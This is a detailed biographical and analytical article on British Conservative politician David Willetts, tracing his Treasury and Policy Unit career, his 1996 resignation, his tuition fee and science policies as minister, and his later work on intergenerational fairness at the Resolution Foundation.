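# David Willetts: from Treasury official to science minister and Conservative peer

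## The Treasury, Downing Street and the Conservative front bench, 1978–2010

David Willetts, Lord Willetts (born 1956), is a British Conservative politician who was Minister for Universities and Science from 2010 to 2014. He was MP for Havant from 1992 to 2015, and then joined the House of Lords as a life peer, whose seat cannot be inherited. Since 2025 he has chaired the Regulatory Innovation Office, a government unit that tries to remove regulatory obstacles to new technologies, according to his official biography, *The Rt Hon Lord David Willetts*.

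Science played almost no part in the first thirty years of Willetts's career. He took a first-class degree in philosophy, politics and economics at Christ Church, Oxford, and joined the Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, in 1978. His website lists his posts there as private secretary (the official who runs a minister's office) to Nigel Lawson and then to Nicholas Ridley, and, from 1982 to 1984, "Principal in the Monetary Policy Division". According to some profiles, he took charge of that division at 26. This is unlikely, because a Principal was a middle-ranking civil servant and someone more senior normally ran a division.

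### The Number 10 Policy Unit

In 1984 he moved to the Number 10 Policy Unit, a small team that advises the prime minister directly. Harold Wilson created it in March 1974, partly because British prime ministers have no department of their own (Clement, 2024, *Filling ‘the hole in the centre’*). Margaret Thatcher could at first also draw on the Central Policy Review Staff, which served the whole cabinet. After the 1983 election she closed it and enlarged the Policy Unit from four people to nine. *Thatcher’s Policy Unit and the “Neoliberal Vision”* (Davies, Freeman and Pemberton, 2023) traces the change through government papers. The unit answered to Thatcher alone, saw all the relevant documents and could reach her through her principal private secretary.

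Willetts described the unit in *The Role of the Prime Minister's Policy Unit* (1987), which he later called, in *How Government works*, his first serious published paper. The 1987 paper says that about eight advisers each briefed Thatcher on a major area of policy, excluding foreign affairs and security. Willetts covered the Treasury and the Department of Health and Social Security. He listed seven functions for the unit, which Clement reproduces. Much of the daily work was advising Thatcher on departments' papers and reporting on how policies were progressing. The unit also acted as a small think tank, took up questions that interdepartmental committees were likely to miss, maintained good relations between departments and Number 10, offered a view from outside the civil service, and gathered ideas from universities and officials. Advisers had no power to decide policy, but they could persuade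 the prime minister, who could then press a minister.

From 1978 the state earnings-related pension scheme (SERPS) topped up the flat-rate basic pension for workers whose employers ran no scheme of their own. About half the workforce belonged to employers' schemes. In April 1983 the Centre for Policy Studies, a think tank that Thatcher had helped to found, proposed personal pensions that each worker would own and carry from job to job. The Policy Unit under John Redwood, a former merchant banker, wanted to go further by abolishing SERPS, making its members take out personal pensions, and letting the employers' schemes wither.

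In a brief of 28 September 1984, Willetts urged Thatcher to abolish the State Earnings-Related Pension Scheme (SERPS). He argued that it would threaten the public finances once it matured early in the next century, and that it undermined her policy of spreading private property. "So SERPS has to go," he wrote. Thatcher underlined the remark three times, and that October she secretly agreed to abolish the scheme. The government published the plan for consultation in mid-1985.

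By then the plan was already in trouble. Contributions to private pensions attracted tax relief, so the Treasury would lose money for years before it saved any. Lawson, now chancellor, objected fiercely when he saw the scale of the losses in April 1985. Redwood and Willetts argued back in the ministerial meetings; the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *1985 Apr 4* list of Downing Street papers shows both men at a meeting with Thatcher and Lawson on 1 May. They got a compromise under which abolition would be phased over three years. Then the consultation went badly. Trade unions objected, as expected, but so did large employers and, to the unit's surprise, the insurance companies that were supposed to sell the new pensions. Insurers could see that policies for low earners would lose money because the small contributions would not cover administrative costs.

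Norman Fowler, the minister responsible, retreated in October. The 1986 legislation kept SERPS but cut the maximum pension from 25 to 20 per cent of earnings, and added voluntary personal pensions. Willetts conceded the point to Thatcher by comparing the original plan to council house sales. He told her that forcing everyone to buy within 18 months, against the wishes of estate agents and building societies, would be trickier than selling to willing tenants over five years.

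Davies and colleagues conclude that Thatcher and Lawson were political pragmatists in a way that Redwood and Willetts were not. That seems right for this episode. But pensions later moved in the direction of the plan. Earnings-related state pensions disappeared in 2016, and pensions in which the saver bears the investment risk came to dominate.

Willetts has claimed smaller successes from the same years. He told the journalist Fraser Nelson that he had helped persuade Thatcher to adopt family credit, a benefit that topped up low wages, and had worked on vouchers that let poorer patients choose modern spectacles over the standard health service design. In *The real father of Cameronism*, Nelson (2006) also credits him with drafting the internal market in the National Health Service. These claims come from a friendly interview twenty years later, and no evidence as detailed as the pensions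 papers supports them.

### The Centre for Policy Studies and civic conservatism

In 1987 Willetts left the civil service to become director of the Centre for Policy Studies, the source of the pensions idea. There he could make publicly the arguments he had previously made in private minutes. He also briefed Thatcher during that year's election campaign as consultant director of the party's research department. In 1988 he published two pamphlets on health care with Michael Goldsmith, a doctor, and in 1991 he published one on family policy.

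Willetts became MP for Havant in April 1992 and continued to write. Much later, Paul Foot, an investigative journalist at *Private Eye*, criticised his 1993 pamphlet on private money in the health service. Foot wrote that it had supplied the "intellectual thrust" for private finance deals there, and that BUPA, a private health company, had paid for the pamphlet.

*Civic Conservatism*, the pamphlet that made his name as a party thinker, followed in 1994. It addresses a question that had occupied Willetts since Downing Street, which he put to Nelson as "what do you add to free-market economics?" His answer was the institutions that stand between the individual and the state, such as families, voluntary organisations and local associations. He argued that Conservatives had talked as if only individuals and the state mattered, and that policy should strengthen these institutions. In a 2008 lecture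 at the London School of Economics, he used game theory to argue that people can learn to cooperate out of self-interest, provided that institutions reward them for returning a favour. Politicians therefore need only design arrangements that make reciprocity worthwhile, rather than try to improve human nature.

Civic conservatism adds something to free-market conservatism. The argument for markets explains why strangers gain from trade, but it explains less about the trust that trade relies on, or why a believer in deregulation starts to worry about drugs and television after having children. (Willetts defined a Conservative as "a free-marketeer with children".) Civic conservatism is a much weaker guide to what to do when a market reform conflicts with an intermediate institution, as the pensions plan of 1984–85 did. Employers' pension schemes are collective bodies between the worker and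 the state, and the Policy Unit had wanted them to wither so that individuals could own their savings directly. A civic conservative would at least have had to explain why these institutions did not count.

Willetts told Nelson that people around Tony Blair had picked up his formula of "markets plus communities" before his own party did. Nelson called him the father of "Cameronism" because David Cameron, Conservative leader from December 2005, was by then winning praise for the softer social message that Willetts had been urging since the early 1990s. Nelson thought the 1994 pamphlet could pass for a Cameron speech. The resemblance, and the fact that Willetts came first, do not establish that Cameron got the message from him. Willetts had backed Cameron's rival, David Davis, for the leadership because he thought only someone with standing on the right could persuade the party to accept a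 more centrist programme. He admitted to Nelson that he had been wrong.

### The resignation of 1996

Willetts became a whip in July 1994. Whips are the MPs who get their party's business through the Commons, partly by persuasion and partly by gathering intelligence on what other members are doing. Three months into the job, he wrote the note that later ended his first spell as a minister.

On 20 October 1994 *The Guardian* alleged that Neil Hamilton, a Conservative minister, had taken undeclared payments for asking questions in Parliament. That day Willetts spoke to Sir Geoffrey Johnson Smith, the Conservative chairman of the Committee on Members' Interests, which would have to deal with any complaint. He then wrote a note for his fellow whips. Hansard (1996) records an MP later quoting it to the Commons. Willetts wrote that Sir Geoffrey could either argue that the matter was before the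 courts and get his committee to set it aside, or investigate quickly, "exploiting good Tory majority at present". The whips were inclined towards the first course, he added, but Sir Geoffrey "wants our advice". The committee eventually took no action against Hamilton.

The note would normally have stayed private. It emerged because Hamilton sued *The Guardian* and the case collapsed, as Wolmar (1996) recounts in *Mr Two Brains had one moment of foolishness*, a title that plays on Willetts's nickname. Newspapers printed extracts in early October 1996, by which time Willetts was Paymaster General, a minister in the Cabinet Office. On 16 October the Labour MP Andrew Miller asked the Commons to refer the matter to its new Committee on Standards and Privileges. Miller argued that whips could manage their party, but that nobody should put pressure on a committee judging a member's conduct, because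 it was acting rather like a court.

In his defence, Willetts told the committee in November that his own note was wrong. He said that Sir Geoffrey had neither mentioned a good Tory majority nor asked for advice, and that he himself, new to the job, had mistakenly thought the whips could offer some. His colleagues corrected him at their next meeting and he took it no further. *Willetts regrets misleading memo* (Wolmar, 1996) reports that Sir Geoffrey partly supported this account, saying he had not had the impression that Willetts was speaking to him as a whip. *The Spectator* was also sympathetic. Its article *A bad shepherd resents an inexperienced Whip* (1996) portrayed Willetts as a clever beginner who had scribbled down his own opinions when his job was to report someone else's.

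This defence could be true only if Willetts had misled his fellow whips. Quentin Davies, a Conservative on the committee, told him that either he had misled the whips in the note or he was deceiving the committee now. The Independent printed the exchange in *'Depressing tale' that brought fierce grilling from fellow Tory*.

The committee's unanimous report criticised Willetts's testimony more severely than the original conversation. It found no clear evidence that he had set out to influence Sir Geoffrey, or had succeeded, according to The Independent's *Sensation! Tory minister does the decent thing*. But The Irish Times's *Willetts resigns office following report of standards committee* reported that the committee found the conversation had gone beyond what was proper and could not accept much of his testimony as accurate. Members were "very concerned that any Member should dissemble",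 and announced that they would normally hear witnesses on oath in future.

The verb "dissemble" came from Davies, who suggested it two nights before the report was published. Labour members had proposed calling the evidence unacceptable. Members of both parties told The Independent, for *Pride that came before the minister's fall*, that Willetts would have got off with a light reprimand if he had apologised. He resigned within hours of reading the report, and maintained in his letter to John Major, the prime minister, that he had told the truth throughout.

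Willetts resigned on 11 December 1996. Some lists of office-holders wrongly end his term on 21 November. Hansard for 11 December records a Labour MP asking whether he would explain his resignation to the House, and newspapers on 12 December reported that he had resigned the day before.

### In opposition

Willetts's disgrace was brief. He took charge of drafting the Conservative manifesto for the 1997 election, which the party lost heavily. In 1998 he joined the shadow cabinet, the group of opposition politicians who each follow and challenge one government department.

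| Period | Shadow post | Party leader |
|---|---|---|
| 1998–1999 | Education and employment | William Hague |
| 1999–2005 | Social security, later work and pensions | Hague, Iain Duncan Smith, Michael Howard |
| May–December 2005 | Trade and industry | Howard |
| December 2005–July 2007 | Education and skills | Cameron |
| July 2007–2009 | Innovation, universities and skills | Cameron |
| 2009–2010 | Universities and skills | Cameron |

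Willetts spent six years on pensions and benefits, his longest front-bench role and the closest to his old Downing Street brief. He now argued that the basic state pension should rise with earnings, not just prices, which many Conservatives thought extravagant. Labour later adopted the policy on the advice of Lord Turner's pensions commission.

Willetts had his worst row with his own party while he held the education post. Grammar schools are state secondary schools that choose their pupils by examination at about age 11. Most parts of England had given them up decades earlier, but many Conservatives still saw them as the best way for a bright child from a poor home to get ahead. In May 2007 Willetts, who had gone to a selective school in Birmingham, gave a speech defending the party's existing policy of not bringing them back. He pointed out that very few pupils at the surviving grammar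 schools came from families poor enough to qualify for free school meals, and concluded that academic selection now tended to entrench advantage. He wanted the party to focus on academies, state schools that run independently of local councils.

His evidence was good on existing schools but could not show what would happen if there were many more grammar schools. A defender could reply that places went to better-off families because there were so few grammar schools. Most of the anger was more about loyalty than data. Commentators in *The Guardian* and *The Times* praised the analysis, *The Daily Telegraph* attacked it, party activists protested, and Graham Brady, the party's spokesman on Europe, resigned so that he could speak up for grammar schools. Cameron backed Willetts in much stronger language than Willetts had used, calling the critics "delusional" and accusing them of "splashing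 around in the shallow end of the educational debate".

Weeks later Willetts lost the schools brief. Gordon Brown, the new prime minister, split the education department in two, and on 2 July 2007 Cameron gave schools to Michael Gove and the junior of the two new departments, Innovation, Universities and Skills, to Willetts. This was a step down, but it is harder to tell whether the speech caused it, because Brown's reorganisation would have forced Cameron to divide the job anyway.

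Although science appeared in none of Willetts's shadow titles, the move brought it formally into his brief in July 2007, because the department he now shadowed had taken over the government's science budget from the Department of Trade and Industry. Science had been in his brief once before, for seven months in 2005, when he shadowed trade and industry. He published nothing substantial on it in either period. The list of books and pamphlets on his website begins in 1987 and covers health care, families, pensions, the future of conservatism and, in *The Pinch* (2010), fairness between generations. The first title about science or technology dates from 2013.

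## Minister for Universities and Science, 2010–2014

After the May 2010 election the Conservatives formed a coalition with the Liberal Democrats, and Cameron made Willetts Minister of State for Universities and Science. Ministers of state usually rank below the cabinet, but Willetts attended it, even though his department, Business, Innovation and Skills, already had a secretary of state there, the Liberal Democrat Vince Cable. Liberal Democrat candidates had signed a student union pledge to vote against higher tuition fees, and the coalition agreement allowed their MPs to abstain. Willetts explained in an Institute for Government interview, *David Willetts*, that he attended cabinet because Cameron had expected from the start that the Liberal Democrats would abstain and leave university finance to him.

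Cable took it on anyway. Willetts said he still did not quite understand why, since the decision helped the Conservatives and badly damaged the Liberal Democrats. The two men had adjoining offices, met every week and kept their staffs small, because larger staffs would have spent their time fighting each other. Willetts also had direct access to George Osborne, the Conservative chancellor, and officials in the department were never quite sure whether to use that connection or fear it.

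### Tuition fees and student loans

Willetts had prepared for the fees decision in opposition. Labour's business secretary, Peter Mandelson, had consulted him on the terms of reference for a review of university funding under Lord Browne, and Willetts had written to Conservative candidates advising them not to sign the student pledge. Browne reported in October 2010. In December the Commons voted, by a majority of 21, to let English universities charge up to £9,000 a year from autumn 2012. The cap in the last year of the old system was £3,375. (Some accounts give £3,225, which was the figure for 2009–10.)

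The government lent students the money for the fee and paid it directly to the university. Students could also borrow up to £7,751 a year for living costs. After leaving university, they repaid 9 per cent of their earnings above £21,000. The government wrote off anything still owing 30 years after repayments first fell due.

A graduate earning £30,000 therefore repaid 9 per cent of £9,000, or £810 a year, whether the debt was £20,000 or £50,000. If neither the salary nor the threshold changed, 30 years of payments would total £24,300. Three years of maximum fees came to £27,000 before interest.

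Many graduates would never clear their debts, so the cost of the policy depended on a forecast of earnings three decades ahead. Officials expressed this cost as the resource accounting and budgeting (RAB) charge, the share of each loan, in present value, that the government expects to lose. McGettigan (2014) explained in *RAB hits 45%* that at a charge of 45 per cent, the government expects 55p back for every £1 it lends.

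The forecast loss on student loans was 28 to 30 per cent in 2010. McGettigan (2014), in *Where RAB stops, nobody knows*, reported that it rose to 35 per cent in 2013, then to 35 to 40 per cent that October and about 40 per cent just before Christmas. In March 2014 it reached 45 per cent. For part-time students the official estimate was about 65 per cent, according to an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Students*. Each percentage point added about £100 million to the cost of a year's loans. But Willetts's department pointed out, in an answer reproduced in *Willetts in Hansard RAB is now 35-40%* (McGettigan, 2013), that a rise in the forecast loss did not affect the current deficit or the national debt. A government trying to cut the deficit could therefore let the loss grow for some time without missing its targets.

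The Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank, warned in 2010 that the government was underestimating the loss, and in October 2012 it put the charge at about 40 per cent. Cable called the institute an outlier. The Business, Innovation and Skills Committee's *Student Loans* (2014), published eight days after Willetts left office, includes the institute's case and the government's replies. Willetts conceded to the committee that the institute's figure had turned out closer than his own, but said it had been "right, for the wrong reasons". He argued that weak earnings had pushed up the charge and that no forecaster could have foreseen them.

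He was partly right. The institute's own director, Bahram Bekhradnia, agreed that low earnings were the biggest cause so far. The threshold stayed at £21,000 while pay fell short of the forecast, so graduates had less income above it. But Willetts's reply did not address Bekhradnia's second objection, that the department's model assumed future pay growth would be spread evenly among graduates. If high earners received most of the growth, they would clear their loans anyway and everyone else would repay less. The department could have corrected this flaw in its method in 2010 without knowing what would happen over the next four years. The committee found a persistent record of miscalculation and called for an urgent review of whether the system was sustainable.

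The unpaid share of loans is a subsidy to graduates who earn little, and the write-off exists to provide it, so a large share does not in itself show that the policy failed. It is harder to judge whether the reform saved public money. In March 2014 The Guardian reported, in an article archived by News Sniffer, that the new system would cost the government more than the old one if the unpaid share reached 48.6 per cent. The forecast was then less than four points from that level. Some years later David Kernohan reported 53 per cent for full-time loans, although by then ministers had raised the repayment threshold, which Willetts had not planned.

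The reform was mostly a disappointment as a saving, but it did much better as a way of paying for universities. Willetts told the Institute for Government that universities had more money for teaching than in 2010, and Times Higher Education's *Time to reflect on reforms* credited him with protecting both student numbers and funding per student, which earlier Conservative governments had failed to do. In Times Higher Education's *David Willetts interview* (2015), he admitted that he would "sometimes kick [himself]" for not linking the repayment threshold to average earnings. With such a link, weak pay growth would have held the threshold down and more graduates would have kept paying.

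### Robbins Revisited and student numbers

Because every student came with a subsidised loan, the government limited how many each university could admit. Willetts wanted to remove the limits. In October 2013 he published *Robbins Revisited*, a pamphlet marking fifty years since Lionel Robbins's report made the case for expanding higher education, and argued that the case still held. That December Osborne announced that English universities could recruit as many students as they wished from 2015. Willetts's website calls the change one of the coalition's great social reforms.

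The MPs on the business committee thought the aim was worthy but could not see where the money would come from. They put the cost at £5.55 billion over five years. The government planned to cover it by selling student loans to investors, but nobody knew how much the loans would fetch. A sale would in any case raise money only once, while the extra students would arrive every year, and the government now expected to lose 45p of every pound it lent them.

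Willetts later linked the two policies, and saw the higher fee as pivotal in raising the number of people who went to university, as Rowlingson (2017) notes in *David Willetts interview*. There is a good argument for this view. When teaching depends on a Treasury grant, each additional student adds directly to public spending, so a government short of money will ration places. Loans loosened that constraint, partly because so much of their cost was not counted in the deficit.

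### The science ring-fence

Willetts came to science with less authority. He was not a scientist and had shadowed the subject only on and off, and he thought researchers would not trust a minister whose first act was to cut their budget. A cut looked likely in the autumn of 2010, when the coalition was setting four years of public spending. Researchers expected to lose up to 15 per cent in cash terms, according to *The appliance of science lobbying* (Jump, 2010).

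By Willetts's account, Cable and the Treasury had already agreed a cut to science when he went behind the department's back and told Osborne and Cameron's chief of staff that the cut would be a terrible start. The Treasury would promise only to look after science if any money was left over in the final sums. On the last Sunday evening, Osborne rang to say the budget would stay flat in cash terms. The next morning, officials told Willetts he had misunderstood, because they had agreed a cut.

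BBC News' *How science was saved from the axe* also credits Cable, the government's chief scientist John Beddington and the research director Adrian Smith, who had supplied the Treasury with the economic evidence it asked for. Jump reports that many people credited lobbying by scientists. Willetts's phone calls probably settled the timing, but they would have been much less effective without a case that the Treasury found embarrassing to refuse.

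The deal held current spending on research, which covers grants, salaries and running costs, at £4.576 billion a year until 2014–15. It also ring-fenced that money, so the department could not move it to anything else. The ring-fence did not cover capital spending on buildings and equipment. The figures below, in millions of pounds, come from Willetts's statement to Parliament of December 2010, which Parallel Parliament's *Science and research funding 2011-12 to 2014-15* (2010) reproduces. The totals are sums of these figures.

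| | 2010–11 | 2011–12 | 2012–13 | 2013–14 | 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-fenced current spending | 4,576 | 4,576 | 4,576 | 4,576 | 4,576 |
| Capital | 873 | 514 | 449 | 416 | 517 |
| Total | 5,449 | 5,090 | 5,025 | 4,992 | 5,093 |

Average capital spending over the four years was 45.7 per cent below the 2010–11 level. With capital included, science spending fell by about 8 per cent in cash terms by 2013–14, and inflation reduced its value further. The Treasury expected inflation to cut the value of the protected budget by just under 10 per cent over the period (BBC News' *Q&A*). The Campaign for Science and Engineering, a lobby group, used later inflation forecasts and put the reduction at 14.4 per cent.

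The campaign's evidence to MPs, CaSE's *Spending Review 2010* (2011), also accused ministers of changing the definition. The "science budget" had previously included the research councils' capital and left out the research money that universities received through their funding council. The coalition reversed both. On the old definition, the campaign argued, ministers could not have announced a freeze at all. (It overstated one figure, giving the capital cut as £1.9 billion. That was the sum that remained. The loss, against four more years at the old rate, was about £1.6 billion.)

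The criticism is fair, but the ring-fence was still worth having. The department's current budget fell by 25 per cent overall, according to *The Spending Review 2010* (2010), and the rest of the department fared far worse than science. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, had modelled several outcomes that summer in *Comprehensive Spending Review 2010* (2010) and described flat cash as "painful but manageable". Research teams also cannot wait for money the way buildings can. In his statement, Willetts openly chose to delay capital projects to pay for research and people.

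He then tried to recover the capital funding bit by bit. He would ask Osborne's advisers what the next budget was meant to achieve and present science as a way of achieving it. When they said they wanted more business investment, he proposed a competition in which universities could bid for £100 million of public money for research buildings if they found twice as much from private partners.

### The Newton Fund and Tim Peake

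The Newton Fund, which began in 2014, provided £375 million over five years for research with emerging scientific powers, including India and Mexico. The money counted as overseas aid, one of the few areas of public spending that the coalition was increasing, so Willetts could pay for international science without drawing on the frozen research budget. The research had to support the partner countries' development, a condition that did not apply to ordinary science grants.

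Britain belonged to the European Space Agency but had long stayed out of its human spaceflight programme, preferring satellites. Willetts brought Britain into the programme and secured a mission to the International Space Station for Tim Peake, a former army helicopter pilot whom the agency had chosen as an astronaut in 2009. Peake flew in December 2015, 17 months after Willetts left office. Willetts also persuaded the agency to open its first major British base, at Harwell in Oxfordshire.

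Labour's last science minister, Paul Drayson, had set up a Space Leadership Council in which ministers, researchers and companies planned together. Officials told Willetts he could pause or review it, but he kept it. He later said its first meeting had helped change his mind about what governments can usefully do for industry.

### Catapults

Willetts had been firmly sceptical of industrial policy. As a Downing Street adviser, he had put a book attacking it into Thatcher's holiday reading. He dated his first doubt about his scepticism to the same years, when the Policy Unit helped to plan Britain's first breast-screening programme and nobody asked whether a British company could make the machines.

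By 2010 Willetts thought Britain withdrew public money too early. Universities did the basic science well, and investors would pay for products that were nearly ready to sell, but few would fund the testing and scaling-up in between. He set up Catapults to fill that gap. These are centres with public and private funding where companies can use equipment and expertise that none could afford alone. The idea came from reports by the entrepreneur Hermann Hauser and the inventor James Dyson. Willetts put the centres in the private sector so that government spending controls would not slow them down.

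The centre for cell therapy, for example, began at a London hospital, where doctors could treat individual patients. It later added production cleanrooms at Stevenage, where new companies could make cells in larger quantities before they had their own factories. As the science moved from cells to genes, the centre changed its name and work to match. Several companies in the field reached valuations above a billion dollars.

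### The eight great technologies

Catapults left open the question of which technologies deserved this help. Willetts began with a government report of 2012 that listed 53 candidates, some of them very narrow, and spent that summer reducing them with advice from the research councils and the government's innovation agency. He looked for technologies with many possible uses, in which Britain had some particular advantage and which had got beyond basic science without yet attracting investors. Osborne tried out the list in a speech to the Royal Society in November 2012 and gave it £600 million a few weeks later. Willetts explained the choices in January 2013 in a pamphlet, *Eight Great Technologies*:

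- big data and energy-efficient computing
- satellites and commercial uses of space
- robotics and autonomous systems
- life sciences, genomics and synthetic biology
- regenerative medicine
- agricultural science
- advanced materials and nanotechnology
- energy and its storage

He added quantum technology soon afterwards. Sceptics, many of them in the Treasury, thought the exercise misguided. They argued that governments had wasted fortunes on Concorde and nuclear reactors, and should support research in general and leave the market to find the winners. Willetts replied that he was backing technologies rather than companies, so the money was less likely to prop up failing firms. He also argued that governments cannot avoid choosing, because they have to decide where to build infrastructure, what to buy and which skills to teach.

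He also invited his audience to come back in ten years and judge the list. His own verdict, *The Eight Great Technologies 10 years on*, appeared in 2023, six months late. He concluded that the list had held up and that the sceptics were wrong to think government could not identify important technologies. Small satellites had boomed, and so had cell and gene therapy. Robotics had gone less well, with British manufacturers having 85 robots for every 10,000 workers, against 200 in the United States. Green Biologics, a synthetic biology company he had singled out in 2013, had closed. He was usually candid about such failures, but he counted the first orbital launch from British soil, in early 2023, as progress without mentioning that the rocket failed to reach orbit.

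None of the eight headings named artificial intelligence. Willetts had expected Britain to excel at clever software that got results with less computing power. He admitted in 2023 that he had probably been too optimistic, because data volume and processing power had turned out to matter more. He wrote that AI had become an industry in its own right and that data was "just the raw material". He could still point to British strength in the field, including DeepMind and nearly half of Europe's 130 AI start-ups. But DeepMind dates from 2010, before the list existed, so its success cannot be a result of the policy.

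The same difficulty affects most of the review. Choosing technologies that later became important was not very hard with headings as broad as "life sciences" and "energy", and it is a different achievement from causing British companies to succeed in them. To show that support helped companies, Willetts cited a study by Stephen Roper of Warwick Business School, in which firms with public innovation funding grew 28 per cent faster over six years than similar firms without it. The study is good evidence for innovation grants, but it does not show that a minister's list directs them better than open competition would.

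Willetts's main regret was that later governments did not persist. Osborne's money lasted five years, but after 2015 a new business secretary, Sajid Javid, disbanded the teams of technology experts and saw the innovation agency's budget cut. New lists followed, of seven technologies in 2021 and five in 2023. George Freeman, who had advised Willetts on life sciences and later became science minister himself, made a similar point to the head of the agency, now called Innovate UK, in July 2026. He had seen "at least four attempts" by successive governments to name the key technologies, and he still could not tell which ones the current government was backing. The exchange is in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *The work of Innovate UK and the Regulatory Innovation Office* (2026). (Freeman's dates for the lists differ from those in Willetts's review.)

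Both sides can draw on this history. The lists overlap a good deal, and the 2021 version also included advanced materials, robotics, energy and genomics, which suggests that informed people looking at Britain's strengths reach similar answers. But a technology may need 15 years of support, and no British list has lasted nearly that long. Sceptics can reasonably say that a policy should be judged by how governments behave. When Freeman asked at the hearing how much Innovate UK would invest in agricultural technology, one of the original eight, its head would not yet give him a figure.

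Willetts concluded that institutions survive changes of minister better than programmes do. The Catapults support this view, as they still received a third of Innovate UK's budget in 2026. But at the same hearing, the Labour MP Emily Darlington said the committee would agree that Catapults were "of varying quality and delivery". Tom Adeyoola, the head of Innovate UK, said that some worked well with the largest manufacturers but struggled to help growing companies, the group Willetts had wanted to reach. He added that earlier comparisons between the centres had used measures that made no sense. So almost 15 years after the first Catapult opened, nobody could say with much confidence which ones deserved their funding. Innovate UK was reviewing the network before its next funding period, which starts in 2028.

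### Departure

Willetts left the government on 14 July 2014, just before a reshuffle, and announced that he would not stand for Parliament again. Greg Clark succeeded him as minister for both universities and science. Willetts had run Conservative policy on universities, in opposition and in office, for almost nine years. The higher education policy website Wonkhe (2014) called him and Cable one of the very few pairs of ministers who had made the coalition work. In Times Higher Education's *Few regrets for David Willetts* (2014), he said his successor's main task would be to defeat Labour's plan to lower fees to £6,000, which he called "populist but incredibly dangerous".

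## The House of Lords, the Resolution Foundation and outside boards

Willetts left the Commons in the spring of 2015 and became a life peer that October, as Baron Willetts of Havant. TheyWorkForYou's *Lord Willetts* dates his entry to the House of Lords to 23 November. Also in 2015, he became executive chair of the Resolution Foundation, a think tank that studies living standards, especially those of people on low and middle incomes. He later became its president and still held that title in September 2026. The foundation had the researchers and data to test an argument he had made in a 2010 book.

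### *The Pinch*

*The Pinch* (2010, second edition 2019) grew out of his work on pensions. He had published a pamphlet on Europe's ageing population in 2003 and an essay, "Heirs to the Baby Boomers", in 2006. The book treats society as a contract between generations, in which working adults pay for children's schooling and for pensioners' incomes and health care because others once paid for them and they expect the same treatment when they are old. This is close to the reciprocity he described in his 2008 lecture, except that nobody repays the favour directly. A generation can therefore take more than its share for a long time before anyone notices.

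In *The Pinch* (2010), Willetts argued that the baby boomers, the large generation born in the twenty years after the Second World War, had done well out of housing and company pensions, while their children faced poor pay, expensive homes and weaker pensions. According to the book's subtitle, the boomers "took" their children's future and should give it back, which makes the harm sound deliberate. Willetts was milder in his foreword to the Resolution Foundation's *A New Generational Contract* (2018), where he wrote that he had never meant to start a war between generations, and that Britain had drifted into policies that weakened the contract between them.

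His own record in office is awkward for the book's argument. Within a year of its publication he had nearly trebled the maximum tuition fee, which fell on the young. Most boomers who went to university had paid no fees, and the reform did not require them to contribute now, although he could reply that graduates repay only when they earn enough.

### The Intergenerational Commission

Willetts recalled that detailed evidence on generations had been surprisingly hard to find when he wrote the book. In 2016 the foundation set up the Intergenerational Commission, with Willetts as chair, which spent two years collecting it. Its members included the heads of the Trades Union Congress and the Confederation of British Industry, the main bodies for unions and employers. Where possible, the researchers compared generations at the same age, because older people usually have more money than younger ones.

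They found that living standards had stopped rising from one generation to the next. The boomers' incomes at 30 had been more than a third higher than the previous generation's. Millennials, born between 1981 and 2000, had incomes at 30 no higher than their predecessors', although the economy had grown by 14 per cent over 15 years. They were half as likely as the boomers to own a home by 30 and four times as likely to rent privately. They spent almost a quarter of their income on housing, while people born between 1926 and 1945 had spent 8 per cent at the same age.

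Household wealth had grown quickly, but no group born since 1960 was building up more than its predecessors had. Most of the growth came from unexpected rises in the value of houses and pensions, which benefited people who already had them. This supports the book's complaint about who ended up with the money, but "took" in its subtitle seems the wrong word, since most of those who gained had simply bought a house at a good time.

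The 2008 financial crisis explains much, but not all, of the stagnation in pay. Even before the crisis, the oldest millennials earned no more at 25 than people born five years earlier had. The Commission partly blamed slower progress in education. The share of people with degrees rose by 37 per cent between those born in 1969–71 and those born in 1972–74, but by only 7 per cent between those born in the early and late 1980s. Young people were also changing jobs less often, so they missed out on pay rises. However, millennials in their late twenties had unemployment rates about 25 per cent lower than the boomers had at that age.

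Public spending posed a separate problem. The Commission expected the annual cost of health, care and social security to rise by £24 billion by 2030 and £63 billion by 2040, largely because the boomers were getting old. If the government paid for this through income tax or borrowing, most of the bill would go to the generations that were already struggling. The Commission therefore looked for money in wealth and among better-off pensioners. These were its main costed proposals:

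| Proposal | Amount | Where the money would come from |
|---|---|---|
| Levy for the National Health Service | £2.3 billion | National Insurance on pensioners' earnings and, at a lower rate, on some private pension income |
| More public money for social care | over £2 billion | A progressive property tax in place of council tax |
| Help for young workers to train or change jobs | £1 billion | Cancelling part of a planned cut in corporation tax |
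| Technical education | £1.5 billion | The same cancelled tax cut |
| A "citizen's inheritance" of £10,000 at age 25 | £7 billion a year | A tax on what people inherit over a lifetime, in place of inheritance tax |

The £10,000 citizen's inheritance would cost £7 billion a year and reach about 700,000 people, who could spend the money only on training, housing, a pension or starting a business. The Resolution Foundation's *Commission calls for a £2.3bn NHS levy and a £10,000 Citizen’s Inheritance* said it would cover up to half the deposit on a typical home outside London.

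Comparisons between generations can hide inequality within each generation. A 30-year-old millennial whose parents own three houses may have better prospects than a baby boomer who is a retired cleaner renting a flat. The Commission's findings partly support this objection. Incomes were more unequal among younger generations than among older ones at the same age. Inheritances would double over two decades, but millennials who already had property wealth stood to inherit more than four times as much as those with none. Almost half of non-homeowners aged 20 to 35 had parents who did not own a home either.

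Wealth is a better guide than age to who should pay more tax, and the Commission's proposals partly reflect this. Four-fifths of the health levy would have come from the richest fifth of pensioners. But comparing generations explains, as a division into rich and poor does not, why a young person on a decent salary now often needs help from parents to buy a home. As that help becomes more important, the gap between generations turns into a gap between families.

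No government has adopted the programme as a whole. Inheritance tax and council tax remain, and 25-year-olds do not receive £10,000. Some later laws resemble parts of it, though ministers may not have got the ideas from the Commission. In 2021 Parliament created a legal framework for pensions in which savers share investment risk. That year it also approved a health and care levy that would have applied to working pensioners, but repealed it in 2022 before that part took effect.

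The closest match is in renting, where the Commission wanted open-ended tenancies to be the only kind of private rental contract, and legislation in 2025 in effect banned fixed-length ones. Willetts (2026), in *Review of William Whyte*, warned that landlords could no longer count on student tenants staying for a full academic year, which might push more students to live at home and limit access to universities. He had written in 2018 that no commissioner was bound by every proposal, so he was free to object, but he was objecting to a predictable effect of a policy his own commission had recommended.

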